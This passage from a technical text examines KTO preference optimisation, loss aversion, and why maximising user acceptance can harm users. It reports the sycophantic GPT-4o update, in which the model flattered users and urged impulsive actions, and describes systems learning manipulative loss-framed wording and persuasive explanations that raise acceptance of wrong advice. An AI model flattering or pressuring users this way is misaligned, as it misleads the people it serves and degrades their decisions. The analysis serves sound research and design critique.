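KTO differs most from prospect theory in what it counts as an outcome. Its reward, r, measures how much training has changed the probability of a text, not what a user gains or loses. If two approved answers have the same reward, they contribute equally to the loss, even if one saved a user an hour and the other saved a minute. The label is the only information about the user that KTO uses. KTO therefore gives no support for applying an exponent of 0.88 to minutes, ratings or acceptance rates.

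### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. GPT-4 then judged each model's answers against the example answers from the fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but did not differ significantly from DPO on Pythia.

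KTO also worked with very unbalanced labels. The researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, raised λ_D to compensate, and still got better results than with DPO on the full data. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. KTO's answers won 63% of comparisons with the example answers, and DPO's won 60%. The difference was within the margin of error. These results are useful to a designer whose users press one button far more often than the other.

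The ablations change one part of the method at a time to show which parts mattered. All models in the table started from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and trained for one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset. GSM8K is a set of mathematics problems, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training method | GSM8K, % correct | BBH, % correct |
|---|---|---|
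| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with the baseline fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a concave curve, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The shape of the curve mattered more than the baseline. With a concave curve like DPO's, most of KTO's advantage over DPO disappeared. That curve pushes harder on an approved answer the further its reward falls below the baseline. The straight line pushes equally hard at every reward, which may explain its collapse on BBH. It did not collapse on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers. There it won 10.3% of comparisons, against 7.8% for DPO and 12.5% for standard KTO. KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

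### Gains weighted at least as much as losses

By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1. After trying other settings, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, λ_U = 1 calls for a λ_D between 10 and 15. After this correction for class balance, gains count as much as losses or more. Loss aversion would put the ratio below 1, and a loss weight of 2.25 would put it at 0.44.

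The closest setting they tested, a ratio of 0.5 on the model in the table above, lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 47.0 and the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, but slightly raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test. Doubling the weight on gains also lowered the GSM8K and BBH scores. The researchers suggest that producing good outputs matters more for most benchmarks than avoiding bad ones, but that a task such as preventing toxic text may need more weight on losses.

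Descriptions of KTO often obscure this result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up because people feel losses more strongly, and then lists default weights of 1 for both. A designer who sets λ_U to 2.25 for this reason would be using a number from money gambles, even though experiments with KTO point in the opposite direction.

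### Human valuation or noisy labels?

KTO may succeed because its loss reflects how people value outcomes, or simply because the loss ignores examples with wrong labels.

Ethayarajh and colleagues support the psychological explanation by comparing losses they call human-aware with losses that are not. A human-aware loss averages some non-decreasing function of the reward minus a baseline. DPO qualifies, with the rejected answer's reward as the baseline, and so does PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The two losses they tested that are not human-aware did no better than DPO and PPO at any model size, and significantly worse at 13 billion parameters and above. But the definition is too broad for the comparison to be much evidence about people. It requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, and it includes the straight-line version of KTO that failed on BBH.

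Human judges provide somewhat better evidence. They preferred KTO's answers to the example answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO. When GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. One would expect KTO to have a larger advantage with human judges if it captures something about human valuation. However, the human test used only 214 prompts for each method and one pair of models, and the judges may have liked some other feature of the answers.

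*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a model that generates images. Human judges preferred its images to those of a DPO-trained model 69% of the time. In a small experiment with artificial data, the researchers also compared three utility curves. With a concave curve, the model avoided undesirable outputs so strongly that it missed the desirable ones too. With a convex curve, it produced too many undesirable outputs. The S-shaped curve gave the best balance. But this experiment involved no people, and in the main experiment the researchers drew 80% of their training examples from the desirable images, which again gives more weight to gains. They describe the choice of utility function as an open question.

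A user may press the wrong button, or approve an answer for a reason unrelated to its content. If the model already assigns an approved answer a very low probability, the label may well be wrong, and KTO's formula gives that example little weight in training. For an approved answer 50 nats below the baseline, the concave curve gives about 150 times as much weight as KTO's logistic curve.

Correct examples that are hard to learn can also have little effect on training, because answers far from the baseline get only a small push. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more training in that case. An answer 50 nats from the baseline gets 3% of the maximum push when β = 0.1 and 94% when β = 0.01.

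A short calculation shows why the logistic curve tolerates random errors. With equal weights and a fixed baseline, an output's loss under one label and its loss under the other add up to 1. If the correct label gives a loss of L and a share ε of the labels are wrong, the average loss is

(1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L) = ε + (1 − 2ε)L

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the model with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest average loss on noisy labels. The concave curve lacks this property. If users make one kind of mistake more often than the other, the errors have the same effect as changing the weights. For example, if users mistakenly approve 30% of bad answers and never reject a good one, each bad answer counts only 40% as much as it should.

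In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for preference pairs and tested it by deliberately flipping labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets and had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the win rates.

| Dataset | Flipped labels | DPO | Logistic curve |
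|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | None | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| Anthropic HH | 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

On both datasets, the logistic curve's advantage grew with the amount of added noise. The curve had an advantage even without added noise, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors. These models trained on pairs and without KTO's baseline, so the results support the shape of the curve but not KTO as a whole.

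Ethayarajh and colleagues make a further argument about users who disagree. Suppose 60% prefer answer A to answer B, 40% prefer B, and the reference model considers B 100 times as likely. With β = 0.1, DPO's best solution still makes B 1.7 times as likely as A. KTO with equal weights always pushes the model towards the majority's choice, A. The argument is a little unfair to DPO, because it compares DPO's final result with the direction of a single KTO step, and DPO also moves the model a long way towards A.

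KTO's loss can also be explained without psychology. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that common training methods estimate how far apart the distributions of preferred and less-preferred outputs are. For KTO, the measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. With equal weights and equal numbers of examples, lowering KTO's loss means raising the average of σ on approved outputs relative to its average on disapproved ones. For any score between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap between these two averages is the total variation distance.

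The noise explanation is better supported. It follows from the formula, and experiments with flipped labels confirm its main prediction for pairs. It also fits the large gain on GSM8K, where answers are right or wrong regardless of how people feel about them. The missing loss aversion is a difficulty for the psychological explanation, and nobody derived the curve from measurements of how people value text. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

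The concave-curve ablation cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that flattening for large losses will help. A better test would compare the two curves on labels that a computer can verify, such as right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, both without label errors and with a known share of them. If the logistic curve helps only when there are errors, its resemblance to human valuation is probably a coincidence.

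### Independent comparisons

Later comparisons do not show that KTO is generally better than DPO. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two models with five preference methods and tested them on material unlike the training preferences. In one task, they trained the models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano chose summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over the reference summaries.

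| Data for supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Reddit | 38.3% | 51.1% |
| Reddit and news | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| News | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| News, with answers and preferences from a larger model | 78.5% | 83.0% |

Whether DPO or KTO does better depends on the fine-tuning data. In the first row, DPO scores far higher than KTO, although KTO had done better in the original experiments on Llama models without fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries scored 83.4%, higher than either method. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a designer adapts a model to new material often matters more than the preference method.

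Differences in settings may explain some of the conflicting results. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step) is usually two to ten times DPO's. A comparison that uses DPO's rate for both methods can therefore understate how well KTO performs.

KTO does not always beat supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to answer factual questions. On NQ-Open, a set of short questions, Qwen3-8B got 35.5% right after KTO and 34.4% after supervised fine-tuning. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 got 8.5% right after KTO and 10.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B had generated the candidate training answers, so they may have suited the other model less well.

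### Successors

A thumbs-down applies to a whole answer, just as a rejection in COMPASS applies to the whole explanation. Several successors try to get more information from each example. Wang and colleagues divide a model's reasoning into steps, such as retrieving a fact or checking a result, and give more weight to those typical of successful or unsuccessful reasoning. This raised the NQ-Open scores to 37.3% for Qwen3-8B and 12.8% for the DeepSeek model. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO with feedback from running individual functions in a program. *ChatAD* (2026), which looks for anomalies in time series, replaces the two labels with a score from 0 to 1 that combines format, correctness, fluency and human preference.

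Other work applies the method to new kinds of output. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses unpaired labels for language models that generate text by diffusion, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts human-aware losses to continuous control tasks. *ToolRec* (2026), which uses KTO to train an on-device assistant that recommends queries to its user, is the closest to the adaptive systems discussed so far.

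Two of KTO's creators have since brought probability weighting back. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) compare online training methods, which keep collecting new answers from the model as it changes, with offline methods, which use a fixed set of answers. Offline training takes less compute but usually works less well. The researchers propose that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce a given output, overestimating the probability of extreme outputs and underestimating that of typical ones. They argue that online answers match this perceived distribution better than a fixed set does.

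They then change offline training in two ways to imitate the distortion. Every few steps, they replace the reference model with a recent version of the trained model. They also limit the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) to between 0.22 and 4.48, so a token that has become ten times as likely counts as only 4.48 times as likely and has no further effect on training.

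With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO (a relative of PPO) had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. The two changes closed this gap without any new answers. With them, GRPO trained more than six times as fast as it did online. In a mathematics task, a smaller model with the changes reached the same accuracy, 59.3%, while collecting new answers 64 times less often. The fixed answers had to be reasonably likely under the reference model, and results were significantly worse with the least likely quarter of the data.

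These results are useful for engineering, but they leave the same doubt about psychology. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and limiting probability ratios was already a common way to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues prove that the limits in PPO and GRPO are a special case of their model of distorted perception. This shows that the two are compatible, but not that people perceive text this way. They took the shape of the distortion from experiments with money and acknowledge that it may not carry over to text. Measuring perceived probabilities over so many possible outputs is impractical, but a narrower study could test the assumption by showing people a set of a model's answers and asking how often they expect each kind to appear.

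## When higher acceptance does not serve the user

A thumbs-up shows that a user approved of an answer at one moment. The user may regret that approval a week later, or stay pleased with the answer even though it led to a bad decision. The option a user is most likely to accept, the one they will later be most glad of, and the one that most improves their decision can all be different. For example, a site manager may accept a short explanation of a building plan, feel pleased about the time it saved, and still have misread a safety step.

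Prospect theory models what people will accept. Kahneman and Tversky offered it as a description of how people choose, not a recommendation. In 1997, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. A value function fitted to acceptances and rejections estimates decision utility. A designer who maximises it assumes that users choose what will feel best or serve them best.

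### Should a system adopt its users' loss aversion?

A designer could use the loss weight λ to decide what is good for users as well as to predict what they will do. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When users choose, they give losses more weight than equal gains.
2. The weight a user gives an outcome when choosing shows how much that outcome matters to the user.
3. A system that acts for a user should weigh outcomes by how much they matter to that user.
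4. The system should therefore multiply losses by the user's λ, even when the user is not there to choose.

The argument has some appeal, since a travel agent who books for a cautious client should book cautiously. Its opening premise is doubtful for small stakes, where the loss-aversion coefficient λ is often close to 1, but the main dispute is whether the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing shows how much that outcome matters.

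*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) argues that people avoid losses because they wrongly predict how bad losses will feel. In one study, some participants played a guessing game that the experimenters had rigged to end in a $4 win or a $4 loss. Others watched and predicted how they would have felt as players. The watchers expected the loss to change their mood more than the win would, but the players who lost were about as happy as those who won.

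In the other study, 51 students received $5 and then won another $5 or lost $3 on a coin toss. They had predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5. The losers felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, while the winners' predictions were accurate. Of the losers the researchers asked, 42% had expected to think about the $2 they would still have, and 75% did.

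These samples were small, and the first game had only about 25 players, too few to show that wins and losses feel the same. Kermer and colleagues also acknowledge that the gift of $5 gave losers an easy consolation. In *Reference Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) describe the wider evidence from ratings of pleasure and pain as mixed. Some studies found that losses had more impact than gains, some found the reverse, and others found no difference.

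Larger losses do seem to hurt more. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) followed 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom for about a decade. In Germany, a fall in household income lowered life satisfaction about twice as much as an equal proportional rise increased it. In the UK, falls increased psychological distress, while rises had no significant effect on it once the researchers controlled for other changes in people's lives. Income did not change at random, so some unrecorded misfortune may have lowered both income and well-being. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that loss aversion is only a forecasting error. A rejected suggestion or a five-minute detour is closer to the $3 coin toss than to a pay cut, so these results don't justify a λ of 2 for most of what an adaptive system shows.

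People can also suffer from a loss before it happens. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, used a British household survey and found that dread of future losses outweighs the pleasure of anticipating equal gains. In their model, these feelings accumulate while a person waits. Suppose a person has an even chance of winning or losing $100, and values the win at 100 units and the loss at −100. Each period of waiting adds 5 units of pleasure for the possible win and 10 units of dread for the possible loss. After three periods, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 115 − 0.5 × 130 = −7.5, although it would be worth zero if the result came at once. Refusing such a gamble is not a mistake. A system can subtract an amount for dread that grows with the wait, which would affect a medical or financial option much more than a choice of route.

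Reference points create a separate problem for the argument, because λ does not determine how much an outcome matters if it is a gain from one starting point and a loss from another. In the problem about a disease that would kill 600 people, most respondents chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and few did when they read about deaths. A system that adopted their preferences would have to recommend a different programme for each description. The system can also create the loss itself by making an option the default. Users will then see any change as a loss, and a score with a high λ will favour keeping the default.

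### What welfare economists reply

A designer does not always have to settle whether loss aversion is a mistake. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) treat that judgment as a parameter and calculate when it affects the conclusion. Suppose a policy lowers people's reference point. If their loss aversion reflects what matters to them, they gain directly because they now compare the same outcome with something worse. If it is a bias, the comparison does not affect their welfare, but they may gain because the bias distorts their choices less.

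In their 2023 working paper, Reck and Seibold show that these two effects point in the same direction under fairly mild conditions, including no diminishing sensitivity. They apply this to German workers, many of whom retire exactly at the official "normal" age. In their simple model, raising that age by a year improves welfare whether or not loss aversion is a bias. Large payments for retiring later would be worthwhile if loss aversion is a bias, but could reduce welfare if it is not.

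The result about reference points is relevant to the forecasts a system displays. If an app predicts 20 minutes and the trip takes 24, a longer forecast would have spared the driver a loss. Taken literally, the simple model implies that the app should predict the longest time possible, just as it implies that the retirement age should be as high as possible. Reck and Seibold give reasons not to go that far, including credibility. An app that predicted an hour for every short trip would lose its users' trust, and until then they would leave home too early.

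Choosing between options is more like changing a price, so the judgment usually matters. In the earlier toll example, switching to the fast route brings a driver $2 of net benefit per trip on a linear score, but prospect theory gives the switch a value of −4.7. If a share π of that value counts towards the driver's welfare, the switch is worth

2 − 4.7π

This is positive if π is below 0.43. But the driver will not compare every future trip with the old route. Suppose the reference point moves to the fast route after five trips. Even with π = 1, the driver loses 13.5 units over those five trips and then gains 2 on each later one, so the total is positive by the twelfth trip. With the same π, a score that applies λ to a single trip would never recommend the switch.

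A more defensible policy is to weigh losses by their measured harm to users, including dread and wasted effort, and to add caution only when users ask for it. If someone says they would rather travel ten minutes longer on average than risk missing a flight, the system should respect that. Their past rejections are a weaker reason for caution, because they may reflect a poor forecast or the way an option happened to be worded.

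### Explanations that users like and explanations that help

An explanation can raise acceptance by making advice sound convincing, whether or not it is right. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who judged reviews or answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help did not do better when the AI explained its answers, but were more likely to accept them, including when they were wrong. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations from language models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, although people relied less on incorrect ones if the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

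Some explanations do help users. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made the advice much easier to check, for example by marking a path through a difficult maze. An acceptance rate can't show whether an explanation helps or harms users, because it combines acceptance of good and bad advice. The table compares two invented styles of explanation for a system whose advice is right 80% of the time. It assumes that users who reject wrong advice go on to make the right decision.

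| | Persuasive style | Checkable style |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept correct advice | 95% | 90% |
| Users accept wrong advice | 70% | 30% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 90% | 78% |
| Right decisions | 82% | 86% |

A system that maximises acceptance, as COMPASS does when the match with the user's state is equal, would choose the persuasive style.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) measured liking and performance in the same task in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or an image that highlighted the relevant features. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a clue that participants had learned to recognise, such as a mention of the weather.

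In a first study, 30 participants liked explanations written as sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with images, so preference partly matched performance. But they made fewer mistakes in a row with decision trees, and those who favoured one type of explanation did not perform best with it.

A second study, with 60 people, compared ways of choosing the explanation for each user. One version of the assistant followed the user's feedback about which types they wanted to see again. Another used a mixture,

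t × (what the user likes) + (1 − t) × (what helps the user avoid mistakes)

where t depended on a neural network's prediction of the user's next turn. If the network was 90% sure that the user would turn the right way, t was 0.9, and the assistant mostly followed the user's taste. If it was 80% sure of a wrong turn, t was 0.2.

The version that followed taste alone received more positive feedback during the task, but users accepted more wrong advice and took more unnecessary steps with it. Afterwards, they seemed to rate it lower for meeting their preferences. Participants gave high ratings to a version based only on their mistakes, not their feedback, although its advantage over the mixture was not statistically significant. Silva and colleagues infer that people cared more about finishing the task well than about seeing their favourite kind of explanation.

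The 60 participants were mostly students and were spread over four comparisons, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The assistant also needed the correct answer, in this case which way to turn, and many real systems don't have it. The mixture did no better than showing everyone sentences, which suggests that a designer should test one good explanation on everyone before building a personalised system.

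### Recommendations that users choose and regret

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) why choices can be a poor guide to what benefits users, even when users know exactly what is on offer. In their model, a person has an impulsive side that wants the next item now and a reflective side that cares about lasting value. The platform sees only how much the person consumes, and high consumption may mean either that the items are valuable or that the impulsive side cannot stop.

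As a simplified example, suppose each item in one feed is worth 1 unit to the user after accounting for the time it takes, and the user has a 50% chance of continuing after each item. The average visit lasts two items and is worth 2 units. In another feed, each item is worth −0.5 units and the chance of continuing is 90%, so the average visit lasts ten items and is worth −5 units. The second feed gets five times the engagement until the user reflects and deletes the app. Whether people return after a break, or keep an app when they clear out their phones, is therefore better evidence of its value than the number of items they accept in one sitting.

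Tastes can also change with exposure. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes a model by the marketing researcher Samsun Knight in which people enjoy a style more as they get to know it and then tire of it. A system optimised for immediate engagement drops unfamiliar styles too early and repeats favourites for too long. Its data then seem to confirm its choices, because users can only select what it shows. In Knight's simulations, moderate prediction error sometimes made listeners better off by adding variety. A designer can add variety without making the predictions worse. The model has not yet been tested on subscribers.

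Even an accurate list can lead a user to choose badly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant that knows each shopper's preferences and shows the two best products. The shopper then compares them but underweights price or quality, whichever stands out less. When price stands out, the shopper multiplies quality by a factor δ below 1 before subtracting the price. The table gives an invented example with δ = 0.5. Its quality column shows what each product is truly worth to the shopper.

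| Product | Quality | Old price | New price | True benefit at new price | Perceived benefit at new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $45 | $44 | $56 | $6 |
| B | $80 | Not on offer | $30 | $50 | $10 |
| C | $40 | $16 | $15 | $25 | $5 |

Without the assistant, the shopper sees only A and C at the old prices and buys A, with a true benefit of $55. The assistant correctly shows A and B. Next to B, A's higher price looks like poor value, so the shopper buys B and gets a true benefit of $50. The shopper is $5 worse off, even though A is still on the list at a lower price than before.

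Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. In their model, it affects some shoppers even when consumers as a group gain. If prices are held fixed, an agent that picks the best product itself, subject to the shopper's approval, avoids the mistake. However, sellers may respond by charging more, so some shoppers can still lose. These results are theoretical and assume that the assistant knows what each shopper wants. They still show that an accurate ranking and a good decision need separate tests.

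### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an overly sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model, and three days later it began to restore the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

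OpenAI repeated the error when it tested the model before release. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

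OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so its account shows that approval data can contribute to flattery but not how much they did here. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

A better training curve would not solve this problem. OpenAI did not say that it used KTO, but the earlier calculation about KTO and wrong labels shows what could happen. With equal weights and a fixed baseline, training pushes against a bad answer that users approve with probability ε with an effective weight of 1 − 2ε. If 60% of users approve a flattering but harmful answer, the weight is −0.2, and training makes the answer more likely. KTO's logistic curve tolerates random errors, but the errors are systematic when most users like a bad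 answer.

### Using loss aversion to press users

A system that estimates how strongly users react to losses can also use wording to get more acceptances. Suppose an offer saves a user $10 but requires sharing personal data, and the user dislikes sharing it so much that the message must have a value of 10 for them to accept half the time. With α = 0.88 and a temperature of 5, the message "save $10" has a value of 7.6, and the model predicts 38% acceptance. If the message is "don't lose your $10", the user may treat the saving as already theirs, so that rejecting the offer becomes a loss of $10. Predicted acceptance is then 80% if λ is 2.25, 50% if λ is 1.31, and still 38% if λ is 1. The offer is the same in every case, so higher acceptance doesn't show that it has become better for the user.

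Real effects are usually much smaller than this. In 2007, O'Keefe and Jensen combined 93 studies of messages about preventing disease and found that messages about gains were more persuasive than messages about losses. In 2009, they combined 53 studies of messages about detecting disease and found the opposite. Both differences were tiny, with correlations of about 0.03 and 0.04. Ferraro and Tracy reported in 2022 that describing pay incentives as losses raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but by only 0.02 in field experiments.

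Homonoff reported in 2018 that a five-cent tax on disposable shopping bags cut their use by more than 40 percentage points, while a five-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had almost no effect. This fits loss aversion, but shoppers may also take a tax as a sign that their community disapproves of disposable bags. In experiments that Luguri and Strahilevitz published in 2021, mildly manipulative screens more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, and aggressive ones almost quadrupled it. Those screens used several tricks, including confusing questions and repeated obstacles, so the result is weak evidence about loss-framed wording alone.

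Targeting users by their individual λ would probably add little, because estimates for single users are so unstable. But a system that tests several wordings and keeps the most accepted one will select loss-framed messages wherever they get the most acceptances, without estimating λ and even if nobody intended to pressure users.

The European Union's AI Act covers some of these cases. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether or not the effect is intended, and the European Commission says in its 2025 guidelines that it can cover techniques a system has learned from human feedback without anyone intending them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A pushy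 message about a faster route probably wouldn't cause enough harm to be banned, but one that steers people in debt towards a loan might.

Two other EU laws have lower thresholds. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their free and informed decisions. The ban does not apply to small companies or to practices already covered by consumer or data-protection law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to traders generally and bans misleading and aggressive practices, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. A true statement about what a user would lose is not illegal in itself. The Commission's 2026 work programme included a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, meant to address manipulative design more directly.

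The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative design, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule that would have required all subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start. That September, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Some states go further for personal data. In California, for example, consent does not count if it was obtained through an interface that substantially impairs the user's choice.

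Under either system, a designer can reduce the risk by always using what the user has now as the reference point in messages, and by not letting the system choose wording based on acceptance alone. To check the wording's effect, the designer can show some users the gain and the loss together, as in "this route takes 30 minutes, and your current one takes 35". If acceptance falls sharply compared with the loss-framed message, the wording accounted for much of the acceptance.

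### What to score instead

The acceptance model is still useful for predicting what users will do with each option. The score should then depend on what happens to users as a result. The system can use the earlier score for outcomes, but with measured values of accepting and rejecting instead of those from the fitted value function. What to measure depends on the task.

- **Comprehension.** For explanations, the system can ask a random sample of users one or two questions about the plan, such as which robot moves first. A wrong answer counts against the explanation even if the user accepted it.
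- **Decision quality.** Where the right answer becomes known, the designer should record acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. In a training exercise, the designer can include wrong advice on purpose, as Silva and colleagues did. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Comparative Explanations*, scored explanations by how quickly they led people to the options they preferred, although only five expert users took part.
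- **Delayed satisfaction.** For matters of taste, the system can ask a sample of users a week later whether they would accept the same option again. Salvador reports that Spotify has tested systems that use early signals to estimate whether a listener will stay with a new podcast over two months.

None of these measures is enough for every task. Users may stay satisfied with flattering advice because they never learn that it was wrong, so satisfaction cannot replace decision quality when the task depends on facts. But a measure of decision quality can miss what the user wants, for example by counting a driver's choice of the scenic route as a mistake.

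These measures also need more data than acceptance does. In the example of the two explanation styles, about 140 responses per style would usually be enough to detect the difference between 90% and 78% acceptance, but detecting the difference between 82% and 86% right decisions would take about 1,300 per style. This is a practical reason teams fall back on acceptance, and it makes a large, shared test of a few explanation styles more realistic than a separate test for each user. If the team uses an early signal in place of a slow measure, it should still repeat the slow measure periodically, because a system optimized for the early signal may weaken the link between them.

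The choice model can also help the system present options fairly. In the shopping example, the model would have predicted that showing A beside B leads the shopper to the worse purchase. The assistant could then keep both products on the screen and show the estimated net benefit of each, $56 for A and $50 for B, with the assumptions behind it. This is better than replacing B with C, which would lead the shopper to buy A but would hide a good product to steer the choice. A manipulative seller would use the same technique, and it fails if the assistant has misjudged the shopper's tastes.
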